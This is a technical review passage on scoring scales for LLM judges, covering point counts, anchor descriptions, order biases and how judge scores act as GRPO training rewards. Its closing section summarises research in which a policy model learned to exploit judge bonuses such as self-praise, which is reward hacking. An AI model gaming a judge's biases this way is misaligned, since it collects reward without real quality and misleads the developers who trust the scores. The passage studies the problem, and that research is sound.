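Kwok and colleagues got a gain of similar size without adding points to any scale. They split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors. Scoring on a single criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

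### Matching the scale to the use

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments used different tests, and a scale can do well on one and badly on the other. Li et al. compared score levels with human ratings and allowed fractional scores. Wang et al. and Kwok et al. tested whether the better of two responses scored higher.

If the scores must match human ratings in absolute value, the sensible default is the human raters' range, so that cutoffs keep their meaning. If no ratings exist yet, a 0–5 scale with fractions is reasonable, though the evidence for it over 0–100 is weak. Using more than 10 or 20 points does little to improve the match, because a judge's bias can exceed the rounding error of even a five-point scale. For example, a judge that scores every response half a point too low on a 0–5 scale is off by 10% of the range.

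Five points are usually too few for ranking responses by a single integer score, because similar responses often tie. A judge that reasons first can use 10 to 20 points, or 0–100 if the developer accepts that most scores will be multiples of five. The recommendation of 10 to 20 points is based on the rounding calculation, because none of these ranking experiments compared a judge's integer scores on a 10- or 20-point scale with the same judge's integer scores on another scale. A judge that scores immediately gains less from extra points, and its expected score is the better choice if the provider returns probabilities.

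Expected scores need fewer points because they can fall between whole numbers. When the judge scored immediately, moving from 9 to 99 points lowered their accuracy by 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points across the two judges and two benchmarks. A five-point scale may benefit slightly more from added points. In *TrustJudge*, averaging over 100 points instead of five reduced the conflicts between Llama-3.1-70B's scores and its own comparisons by about 2 percentage points. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids most of the loss from using only five points and keeps every score to one digit. Letters can extend the scale to 20 points while keeping each score to one character.

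A developer can also measure the noise directly by having the judge score a sample of responses, similar to those it will grade, several times each on a fine scale. If the standard deviation of repeated scores is 8 points out of 100, steps much smaller than 8 will add little, so a scale with about 13 points is enough. If a large share of pairs still tie on that scale, the judge is probably giving most responses one of a few scores, and adding more points is unlikely to help.

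## What do written descriptions of the points change?

Anchors help a judge decide which score to give, and can be labels, written descriptions, conditions to count or scored examples. In controlled tests, stating the criterion and describing the two ends of the scale was enough to get most of the agreement with human graders. Describing the points in between added little on most tasks. Researchers know much less about whether descriptions spread the scores out.

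### One criterion in four forms

Suppose a judge grades answers to a parent who asks about a child's fever. The criterion is how well each answer explains when the child needs a doctor, and the scale runs from 1 to 5. The instructions could take any of these forms:

- Labelled endpoints: 1 is no guidance and 5 is complete guidance.
- A description for every point: 1 is no guidance. 2 is general advice, such as "see a doctor if you are worried". 3 is one specific trigger, meaning a temperature, a duration or a danger sign. 4 is two or more triggers. 5 is two or more triggers plus which of them need emergency care.
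- An additive scale: start at 1 and add a point for each of a temperature or time limit, a danger sign, a statement of which signs need emergency care, and a stricter rule for young babies.
- Scored examples: the prompt includes answer B below with a score of 2 and answer E with a score of 4.

In the table, "open" means that the instructions leave the score to the judge.

| Answer | Endpoints | Every point | Additive | Examples |
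|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doesn't mention doctors | 1 | 1 | 1 | open |
| B: see a doctor if worried | open | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C: see a doctor after three days | open | 3 | 2 | open |
| D: after three days or above 40°C | open | 4 | 2 | open |
| E: after three days or if breathing is difficult | open | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| F: as E, plus any fever in a baby under three months | open | 4 | 4 | open |

The full descriptions give D, E and F all a 4, so they separate 12 of the 15 possible pairs. The additive scale separates those three answers but ties A with B and C with D, so it separates 13 pairs. With endpoints alone, the judge might separate all but one of the pairs or almost none. With examples, the judge has to match each new answer to one of them, and it may match on length or style.

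Describing every point assumes that good qualities arrive in a fixed order. An answer whose only advice is to call an ambulance if the child can't breathe meets part of the description for 5 but not the one for 4. An additive scale scores that answer easily, but it gives every condition equal weight and relies on the judge to add correctly. The yes/no sums described earlier leave the adding to a program and allow unequal weights.

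Prompts can also mix these forms. A prompt for grading research papers in *VoirDire* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10 but leaves 2, 4, 7 and 9 undescribed. The judge may use these scores for papers that fall between two descriptions.

### Does more description improve agreement with people?

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose judges with increasing amounts of guidance. The generic prompt asked the judge to rate a response's quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The fullest prompt defined the criterion and described all five points.

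The test covered 34 criteria from eight datasets, including summaries, conversations, stories and reasoning problems. For each response, Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 gradings. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Every point described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
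| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the average correlation by 0.037, and adding the definition and descriptions together raised it by another 0.017. That second gain came entirely from two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. The effect also varied by dataset. Full descriptions raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one set of stories, left it at 0.426 on conversations, and lowered it from 0.342 to 0.328 on summaries of opinions.

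Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a grading prompt, using each text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model. On fluency, perplexity correlated better with human ratings (0.430) than scores from the prompt with full descriptions did (0.312). A judge's scores can therefore agree with human ratings of prose quality even if the judge isn't following the descriptions.

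Descriptions mattered more in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), which used BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for each task. Removing the criterion and its point descriptions lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama 3.1 70B. But removing only the descriptions of 2, 3 and 4 left the correlation about the same as with all five.

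The two results are compatible if descriptions help mainly by giving the judge information it couldn't guess. A capable model already has a notion of coherence, but it may not know what a particular task requires. Consistent with this, Llama 4's agreement with human graders on one question fell from 0.638 to 0.561 when *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) replaced a detailed essay rubric with a generic one.

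Adding words to the criteria can help or hurt. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short examples improved agreement between judges and people, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by 15–20%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics without human labels. On news summaries, the procedure raised agreement among the judges by at least 0.05 from a baseline of 0.577, but agreement with experts didn't detectably change (−0.007). Revising anchors until several judges agree may therefore only lead them to make the same mistake.

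There is little direct evidence on additive scales. The closest comparison is in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. A single rubric reduced average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale relative to baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods, and grading a list of items had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models. The last two methods resemble an additive scale, but neither isolates the effect of asking a judge to count points within one grade.

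### Do judges follow the description or the number?

If a judge follows the written descriptions, it shouldn't matter which number is assigned to each description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, then converted the scores back to the original scale. They also repeated the original prompt to measure how often scores changed by chance.

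On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when given the same prompt again and 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced this agreement in 34 of 35 cases. The judges mostly followed the descriptions, but the numbers also affected their scores somewhat. Averaging the scores from the two directions usually improved agreement with people, though averaging any two gradings also reduces noise and breaks ties.

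The numbers used to label the points can also matter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared seven-point scales labelled 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. For toxicity, the average score differed from the human average by more than 0.2 points in 20% of judge designs using 1 to 7 and 73% of those using −3 to 3. For sentiment, the figures were 3% and 0%. This may be because sentiment naturally runs from negative to positive, while toxicity has no obvious negative side.

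The order of the descriptions also changes scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listing them from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench and 46% of those from the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18% and 31%, respectively. Some of these changes are probably noise, but the experiment didn't repeat the original prompt, so we can't tell how many. The changes weren't always harmful, since GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 with the descending list.

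In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the list of score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. Changing the order changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts. For the judges that benefited from averaging over ten orders, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement, so a developer who already averages several gradings can shuffle the list between them without running more of them.

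### Do anchors spread the scores out?

The experiments that removed point descriptions measured agreement but didn't compare score histograms with and without them. Indirect evidence suggests that descriptions alone often fail to prevent crowding. Prometheus, an early judge model released in 2023, was trained on five-point scales with a description for every point. Girrbach and colleagues used prompts based on its template and still found scores crowded near the top, even though three of their twelve judges were models trained for grading.

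A description can't help if the judge doesn't recognise the fault described. Murugadoss and colleagues plotted scores for logical correctness and found that only GPT-4 gave low scores to flawed solutions, while the other judges mostly rated them very good.

Giving the judge the correct answer can help more than describing the points. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges grade answers already known to be right or wrong on a scale of 1 to 5. Without the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled, from 1.59 to 3.30 points. This works only for questions with a known answer, which many open-ended tasks lack.

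Scored examples can sharply change the distribution of scores, sometimes for the worse. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* grew out of work on a financial assistant, where adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses. In its experiments, a reference answer with a score between 1 and 4 pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 judges toward that number. A reference answer with full marks didn't distort the scores this way, and its correlations with human scores were among the best. So if a prompt has room for only one example, it should be a top-scoring one.

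The source of an example's score also matters. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has the judge score a response to another prompt in the same category, then uses that response and score as the example. This costs little, but a judge that gives nearly every good response a 9 will also give the example a 9.

### The trouble with "partially satisfied"

Middle points are hard to describe because a response can fall short in many ways. In StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese AI company describes training a model to write research reports. Its judge first marked each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied". StepFun then reduced the three levels to two:

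| Verdict | Positive criterion (a quality to reward) | Negative criterion (a fault to penalise) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

Criteria that describe faults can carry negative weights, so scoring a 1 on one of them lowers the total. A half-met requirement adds nothing to the total, and a partly committed fault lowers it as much as a full one. StepFun argues that the middle level made the reward unstable and that giving no credit for partial success stops the model from exploiting low-quality output. It also says the stricter mapping speeds up training, but it reports no agreement figures and no comparison run with three levels.

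Switching from the old mapping to the new one can reverse the order of two reports. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria worth 1 each and one negative criterion worth −1. A report that partially satisfies all three gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the old mapping and −1 under the new one. A report that satisfies none of them gets 0 under both.

The change can reduce or increase noise, depending on where the judges disagree. For a positive criterion, it removes disagreements between "partially" and "not" but doubles the size of those between "partially" and "fully". If a judge grades a half-met requirement as fully met 20% of the time, partially met 60% and not met 20%, the variance of its reward rises from 0.10 with three levels to 0.16 with two. If the shares are instead 5%, 60% and 35%, the variance falls from 0.078 to 0.048. StepFun's observation that agreement is low in the middle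 doesn't show which case applies.

The main objection is that partial credit carries information early in training, when few responses fully meet any demanding standard. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes this argument for credit across criteria, where a response earns something for meeting one of three. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 responses earned any reward under a pass/fail rule, compared with 62.2% under graded rewards. But that rule applied to the whole response, whereas StepFun's mapping still lets a report earn credit for each criterion it fully meets.

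*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests credit within a criterion more directly, by training models on either true/false verdicts or 0–10 ratings for each criterion. The ratings produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, they did so in seven of eight, with an average gain of 0.011 on a 0–1 scale. The ratings also produced fewer ties in all eight training setups, although they weren't consistently more accurate. The comparison uses final scores, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came early in training.

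According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), partial credit can also leave a model stuck on partly correct outputs if the model is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges giving high scores for a criterion even when the required content was missing. Training rewards rose, but stronger judges found that the responses met fewer of the criteria.

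*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps partial scores but sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A response that partly meets one essential criterion and fully meets the rest still earns credit, so a promising response can rank above a poor one.

### Rewriting anchors after a pilot

An anchor can compress scores even with a perfect judge. If most responses meet the top description, they all get the top score. If none do, the top point goes unused and the scale effectively has one fewer score.

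Suppose a developer grades 200 fever answers with the full descriptions above and gets the old histogram below. Three quarters score 4, and none score 5 because no answer explains which signs need emergency care. By the earlier formula, 59.5% of random pairs tie. The developer reads the answers that scored 4, looks for differences that matter to a parent, and writes new descriptions that separate the answers by those differences. The developer also merges the two lowest points, because they held few answers.

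| Score | Old share | New description | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | No guidance or only general advice | 8% |
| 2 | 6% | One specific trigger | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | Several triggers, but only limits or only danger signs | 20% |
| 4 | 75% | Both limits and danger signs | 35% |
| 5 | 0% | Both, plus a stricter rule for young babies | 20% |

The tie rate falls to 23.8%. Among the six sample answers, only A and B still tie.

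Before rewriting the descriptions, the developer should have people grade some of the responses with the old ones. If people also give most responses a 4, the descriptions are too coarse. If their scores are more spread out, the judge is the problem, and new wording may not help. The ends of the scale are easier to test. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges gave an empty answer sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave a reference sheet an average of 99% of full marks.

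After the developer rewrites the descriptions, people should compare some of the responses that no longer tie, preferably ones the developer didn't read while drafting. A lower tie rate alone doesn't show that the new descriptions measure anything useful, because splitting the responses that scored 4 by length would lower it just as well.

A top point that no answer reaches is sometimes worth keeping. The developer here dropped the emergency-care requirement because no answer met it. That makes sense for choosing among existing answers, but a model in training might learn to meet the requirement.

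The rewrite also breaks comparisons with earlier scores. The average falls from 3.65 to 3.42 although the answers haven't changed, and a cutoff of 4 now keeps 55% of them instead of 75%. An old 4 could be a new 3, 4 or 5, so no formula can convert it. Converting new scores to old ones is easier, because a new 3, 4 or 5 corresponds to an old 4 and a new 2 to an old 3. Splitting a crowded point therefore keeps scores more comparable than redefining the whole scale does.

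Even that conversion assumes the judge applies both sets of descriptions exactly, and the financial assistant's shifting scores suggest it may not. It is safer to grade one set of responses with both versions and measure the difference. If the old responses are still available, regrading all of them avoids the conversion and may cost little with a small judge.

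## How does the scale affect training when the score is the reward?

Most of the studies below use a training algorithm that only compares responses to the same prompt, so the range of the scale hardly matters, but ties, noise and the spread of each criterion matter a great deal. The experiments suggest that a judge's scores make a poor reward when they barely vary. They don't yet show that replacing one judge's integer score with its expected score produces a better model.

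### From scores to updates

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight or sixteen, and the judge scores them all. A program then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + small constant)

The training step makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, roughly in proportion to the advantage. The constant only prevents division by zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while Zhang and colleagues leave it out and apply the formula to separate rewards for each token.

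### Shifting or stretching the scale

Suppose a program replaces every reward r with a × r + b, where a is positive. The group mean becomes a × mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × deviation. Ignoring the small constant, both a and b cancel:

(a × r + b − a × mean − b) / (a × deviation) = (r − mean) / deviation

Dividing a 4 and a 5 by 5, or mapping the scale to run from 0 to 1, therefore doesn't change the updates they produce. The updates also stay the same if a judge scores every response to a prompt one point too low, although the same offset would make a pass mark unreliable.

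The cancellation applies only to linear changes to the whole reward. Squaring or clipping the scores changes their relative spacing. If the reward is the judge's score minus a length penalty, rescaling only the score from 0–1 to 0–10 makes the penalty a tenth as large relative to the score.

### Tied groups

When all eight responses get the same score, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group produces no update, although the developer has spent compute generating and grading it.

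The responses in a group are more likely to all get the same score when the scores for that prompt are concentrated on one value. If each of eight responses independently has a 90% chance of a 4, all eight get a 4 in 43% of groups (0.9⁸). If the chance is 55%, that happens in under 1% of groups. Pass/fail rewards have the same problem on hard tasks. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups.

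### Seven 4s and one 5

Suppose seven responses get a 4 and one gets a 5. The mean is 4.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each 4 has an advantage of −0.38 and the 5 has an advantage of 2.65. Seven 1s and one 5 would give the same advantages, so the size of the update doesn't reflect how much better the best response is.

Now suppose the program reads the judge's score probabilities for the same eight responses.

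| Response | Integer score | Advantage | Expected score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.38 | 3.7 | −1.37 |
| B | 4 | −0.38 | 3.8 | −1.03 |
| C | 4 | −0.38 | 3.9 | −0.69 |
| D | 4 | −0.38 | 4.0 | −0.34 |
| E | 4 | −0.38 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| F | 4 | −0.38 | 4.3 | 0.69 |
| G | 4 | −0.38 | 4.4 | 1.03 |
| H | 5 | 2.65 | 4.6 | 1.71 |

With integer scores, training discourages G as much as it discourages A, although the judge rated G almost as highly as H. With expected scores, training encourages G, discourages A more strongly and relies less on H. This is an improvement if the fractional differences reflect quality.

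### Noise at full strength

If they don't, dividing by the standard deviation makes things worse, because it makes the squared advantages average 1 in every group that isn't fully tied. Eight expected scores between 3.99 and 4.01 therefore produce as strong an update as eight scores spread from 1 to 5.

Noise does the most harm in groups of responses with similar scores, because it makes up more of their variance. Re-scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points makes up 4% of the variance in a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 80% when the standard deviation of true quality is 0.05. Both groups affect the policy equally strongly, so it makes sense to screen a judge on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

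Rounding to integer scores sometimes prevents noise in the judge's opinions from affecting training. If the judge's opinions of all eight responses in a group are close to 4.0, every score rounds to 4 and the group has no effect on training. But if the opinions are close to 4.5, the same noise produces a random mix of 4s and 5s.

### Leaving out the division

Some versions of the algorithm only subtract the mean. The seven 4s then get an advantage of −0.125 and the 5 gets 0.875. In a group whose scores all fall between 3.99 and 4.01, the advantages are at most 0.02 in size, so groups with tiny differences have almost no influence.

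Adding a constant to every score still has no effect on training, but multiplying the scores by a constant now does. Scores on a 1–5 scale give advantages four times as large as the same scores mapped to 0–1, which can act like a higher learning rate. Compressing some scores more than others matters more. If a judge spreads its scores half as widely on legal questions as on medical ones, the legal questions have half as much influence on training.

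A larger constant in the denominator is a compromise. With a constant of 0.1, a group with a standard deviation of 0.29 keeps 74% of its usual advantage, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps 9%. The constant has to suit the scale, because 0.1 is a much larger share of a 0–1 range than of a 1–5 range.

Papers don't always make clear whether they divide by the group's standard deviation. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes updates based on the reward minus the group mean. Liu and colleagues give a formula that includes the division, but their settings list "per-group standardization" while also listing reward scaling as switched off.

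### Compression changes a rubric's weights

The written weights of a rubric don't determine how much each criterion influences training. A criterion can change the ranking within a group only to the extent that its scores differ within that group. If the criteria are uncorrelated, each one's share of the reward variance is:

share = (weight × standard deviation)² / sum of (weight × standard deviation)² over all criteria

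If two uncorrelated criteria each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, the second contributes (0.5 × 0.4)² = 0.04 of the total variance of 0.0425, or 94%. A response that is one standard deviation above average on the first criterion and half a standard deviation below average on the second scores below average overall (0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05), so training discourages it.

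Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would equalise the two shares. That is sensible if the judge compresses its scores on the first criterion but still orders the responses correctly. If the responses really are alike on that criterion, however, the larger weight mostly amplifies noise.

Yes/no criteria have this problem even with a perfect judge. A criterion that 80% of responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.10 for one that 99% meet. With Gunjal and colleagues' category weights, an optional criterion (weight 0.3) that half the responses meet contributes 2.3 times as much variance as an essential criterion (weight 1.0) that 99% meet. A developer may be happy with this, since the policy has little left to learn about the essential criterion, and that criterion regains influence if responses start to fail it.

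Noise also increases a criterion's influence. If the judge effectively flips a coin on a criterion, its verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for a yes/no score.

### Differences that repeat

Telling a useful criterion from one that yields random verdicts requires repeated verdicts on the same response. With only one verdict per response, the variance is 0.25 whether half the responses always pass and the other half always fail, or the judge passes each response at random with probability 0.5.

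Yin and colleagues build a reward on this idea. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks each response against each criterion five times. A statistical model estimates the probability that stable differences between responses account for at least half of the variance in the averaged verdicts. If that probability is below a threshold, the program normally drops the criterion from the reward for that prompt.

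They compared this with a plain weighted sum of all criteria and with POW3R, a method that favours criteria on which responses differ without checking whether the differences repeat. The table shows scores on held-out HealthBench conversations, averaged over three runs.

| Criteria in the reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 69.7 |
| More weight on those that differ between responses (POW3R) | 47.7 | 72.0 |
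| Only those with repeatable differences | 49.7 | 74.3 |

Favouring criteria with more spread helped, and checking that the spread was repeatable seems to have helped more. The plain sum also averaged repeated verdicts, so extra judge calls don't explain the gain over it. The new method also did best on the finance, law and general professional tasks. Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the signals on HealthBench.

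Increasing from five to seven verdicts took 40% more judge calls and changed the scores by at most 0.54 points. Having the judge always pick its most probable token made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### Judges whose scores barely vary

Han and colleagues work out what happens when a quality score is nearly constant. In their setup, a planner model writes the reasoning for a programming or mathematics problem, and a frozen second model turns it into a program or an answer. Half of the planner's reward depends on whether the result passes. The other half is the reasoning's quality score multiplied by the reasoning's uplift, which is the success rate with the reasoning minus the success rate without it.

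Let q be the success rate with a given piece of reasoning and q₀ the success rate without any. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same quality score c, the expected reward is:

0.5 × q + 0.5 × c × (q − q₀) = 0.5 × (1 + c) × q − 0.5 × c × q₀

Within a group, c and q₀ are constants, so this is just q, stretched and shifted. The judge adds no ranking information beyond the pass/fail result.

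Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score the reasoning from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, which allows 101 different scores. The model gave a 10 to 573 of 600 logged samples. If scores were independent, 69% of groups of eight would consist entirely of 10s, so the score would not distinguish between the samples in those groups.

They then trained planners with different rewards and tested them on 1,228 programming problems.

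| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 52.3% |
| Pass/fail plus prompted judge × uplift | 51.5% |
| Pass/fail plus trained scorer × uplift | 54.9% |
| Pass/fail plus trained scorer, no uplift | 51.6% |

The prompted judge did about as well as no judge, as the formula predicts. Each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so the 0.8-point difference between those two rows could easily be chance.

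The trained scorer did better, but the spread of the scores was not the only difference in the comparison. Han and colleagues had trained it to separate good reasoning from versions with a planted flaw, and it ranked 99% of such pairs correctly on held-out mathematics problems. It may have helped because it noticed more errors.

The last row of the table shows that a well-spread score isn't enough to produce the gain. Without the uplift term, the same scorer could reward reasoning that looked good but didn't help the second model, and the gain disappeared.

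A finer and less noisy uplift estimate didn't reliably help either. Han and colleagues estimated uplift from one, three or five attempts with and without the reasoning, and the planners solved 53.8%, 54.9% and 53.2% of the problems, respectively. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes a more general argument about reward variance. It proves that learning is slow when a policy's responses get nearly equal rewards, however accurate the reward model is. A simple bound gives the intuition. For one prompt, the gradient of the average reward, which determines the update, can't be larger than:

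standard deviation of the reward × a factor that depends only on the policy

The paper also shows that a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training, and that a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another. For example, a judge might give a weak model's answers a wide range of scores but give nearly all of a strong model's answers a 9. A developer should therefore measure the spread of scores on responses from the model that will be trained, and again as that model improves.

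Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes up for a uniformly small spread, but not for ties.

### Graded rewards against pass/fail rewards

Kwok and colleagues tested expected scores as an extra reward in two settings. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, they trained a robot policy to handle a ketchup bottle. The judge used frames from each attempt to rate progress at each step, and the program added a multiple of the rating to the environment's own reward. Training reached the same success rates in about 1.8 times fewer steps, and the final success rate was 0.76 instead of 0.69, averaged over five runs.

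In the other setting, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They added a reasoning score to the usual reward for correctness and format. This score came from a tournament in which the judge compared the responses using expected scores. The gain was much smaller, with training reaching the same accuracy about 1.1 times as fast, or in about 10% fewer steps, averaged over three runs.

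Both comparisons used sparse rewards, not an integer judge, as the baseline. They show that graded feedback can help when a pass/fail reward leaves many groups tied. An integer score from 1 to 5 might have given much of the same benefit. The robot experiment also used soft actor-critic, a different training algorithm, so the derivations above don't apply to it.

In the mathematics setup, suppose all the responses in a group are wrong and have the same format. Their rewards then differ only through the reasoning score, which the program multiplies by a weight β. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, β cancels. The judge's scores then determine the group's whole update, and a small β does not weaken it. A small β limits the judge's influence only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

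### The two-judge experiment

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing probability-weighted scores against integers as a training reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions for 100 steps, with eight responses to each of eight prompts per step. Their best method, published in October 2026, uses two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and has two parts:

- The reward is a weighted average of the judges' expected scores. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + the variance of its score distribution), so a more confident judge counts for more.
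- A filter removes responses on which the judges disagree by more than 30% of the range, or 1.2 points on a 1–5 scale. The program replaces the reward of such a response with the mean of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

The table gives the trained models' scores on 3,931 English HealthBench conversations.

| Reward | Disagreement filter | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.257 |
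| DeepSeek, integer | no | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini, integer | no | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o-mini, integer | yes | 0.342 |
| Both judges, integer | yes | 0.295 |
| Both judges, probability-weighted | no | 0.330 |
| Both judges, probability-weighted | yes | 0.364 |

The earlier gain, from 0.295 to 0.364, compares the two runs that use both judges and the filter. It looks large partly because 0.295 is surprisingly low. Either judge alone scored higher than that without any filter, and GPT-4o-mini's integer scores with the same filter reached 0.342, 2.2 percentage points below the full method. Without the filter, probability-weighted scores reached 0.330, slightly below the best single judge.

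The switch from integers may have changed more than how the program read the scores. Integer scores come with no variance, so both judges got equal weight. It is unclear whether the number of points also changed. The settings list ten points for integer runs, but the appendix with the prompts mentions the 1–10 scale only for a different pair of judges, Gemini and DeepSeek. The 0.342 run used integers from 1 to 5, but the 0.295 run could have used either scale.

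No run uses a single judge's expected score as the reward, so the experiment can't show whether a developer with one judge should replace the judge's integer score with its expected score.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of points once, using probability-weighted scores without the filter. On a subset of 1,000 conversations, the model trained with the five-point scale scored 0.263, the one trained with the seven-point scale scored 0.254, and the untrained model scored 0.266. Neither training run appears to have produced an improvement that this test could detect, so the comparison provides little evidence about which scale is better for training.

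Some evidence also suggests that the results would vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues report repeated runs for their science test but not for HealthBench, where the error bars cover only the choice of test conversations. Replacing the confidence formula with the probability of the judge's most likely score lowered the result on the subset from 0.336 to 0.214. That is a large drop, given that the replacement often changes the reward only slightly. For example, if one judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, and the other puts 95% on 4 and 5% on 3, the combined score is 4.16 with the confidence formula and 4.12 with the replacement.

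Changing the filter's threshold also had erratic effects. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, filtering out 5% of responses raised the score on the subset from 0.314 to 0.330, but filtering out 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few responses seems unlikely to do that much damage, and chance differences between runs are a plausible explanation.

On the science questions, with five models trained per setting, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

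The filter may also remove responses that the judges don't really disagree about. It compares the judges' scores directly, so it can remove a response because one judge is more lenient, even though a constant offset would cancel in GRPO. In four later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had scored 99.6% of them higher than DeepSeek had. But some of these gaps came from serious errors. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to a response that contradicted an essential criterion, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Subtracting each judge's group mean from its scores before comparing them would show how many of the disagreements are about particular responses.

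### Does a finer reward teach the judge's biases?

An expected score can reflect a judge's small preferences as well as small differences in quality. Suppose a judge would give eight responses an expected score of 4.00, except that it adds 0.05 to the four that end with an offer of further help. Integer scores would tie all eight, but the expected scores are 4.05 and 4.00. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. This bias favors the offer on every prompt, so it doesn't average out over many prompts as random noise largely does.

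Without the division, the advantages are only +0.025 and −0.025. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias's share of the variance, which would be less than 1% in the group with expected scores from 3.7 to 4.6. Small biases are therefore most dangerous when responses are nearly equal in quality, which may happen late in training.

Rounding scores to integers does not reliably protect against a small bias in the judge. If the judge's unrounded scores are spread evenly between the integers, an upward bias of 0.05 points raises 5% of responses by a whole point, so its average effect is still 0.05 points. Rounding hides the bias completely only when all the responses round to the same score, and then it also hides small improvements.

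*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies do learn such biases. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and started earlier when the feature had already been more common in good responses. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

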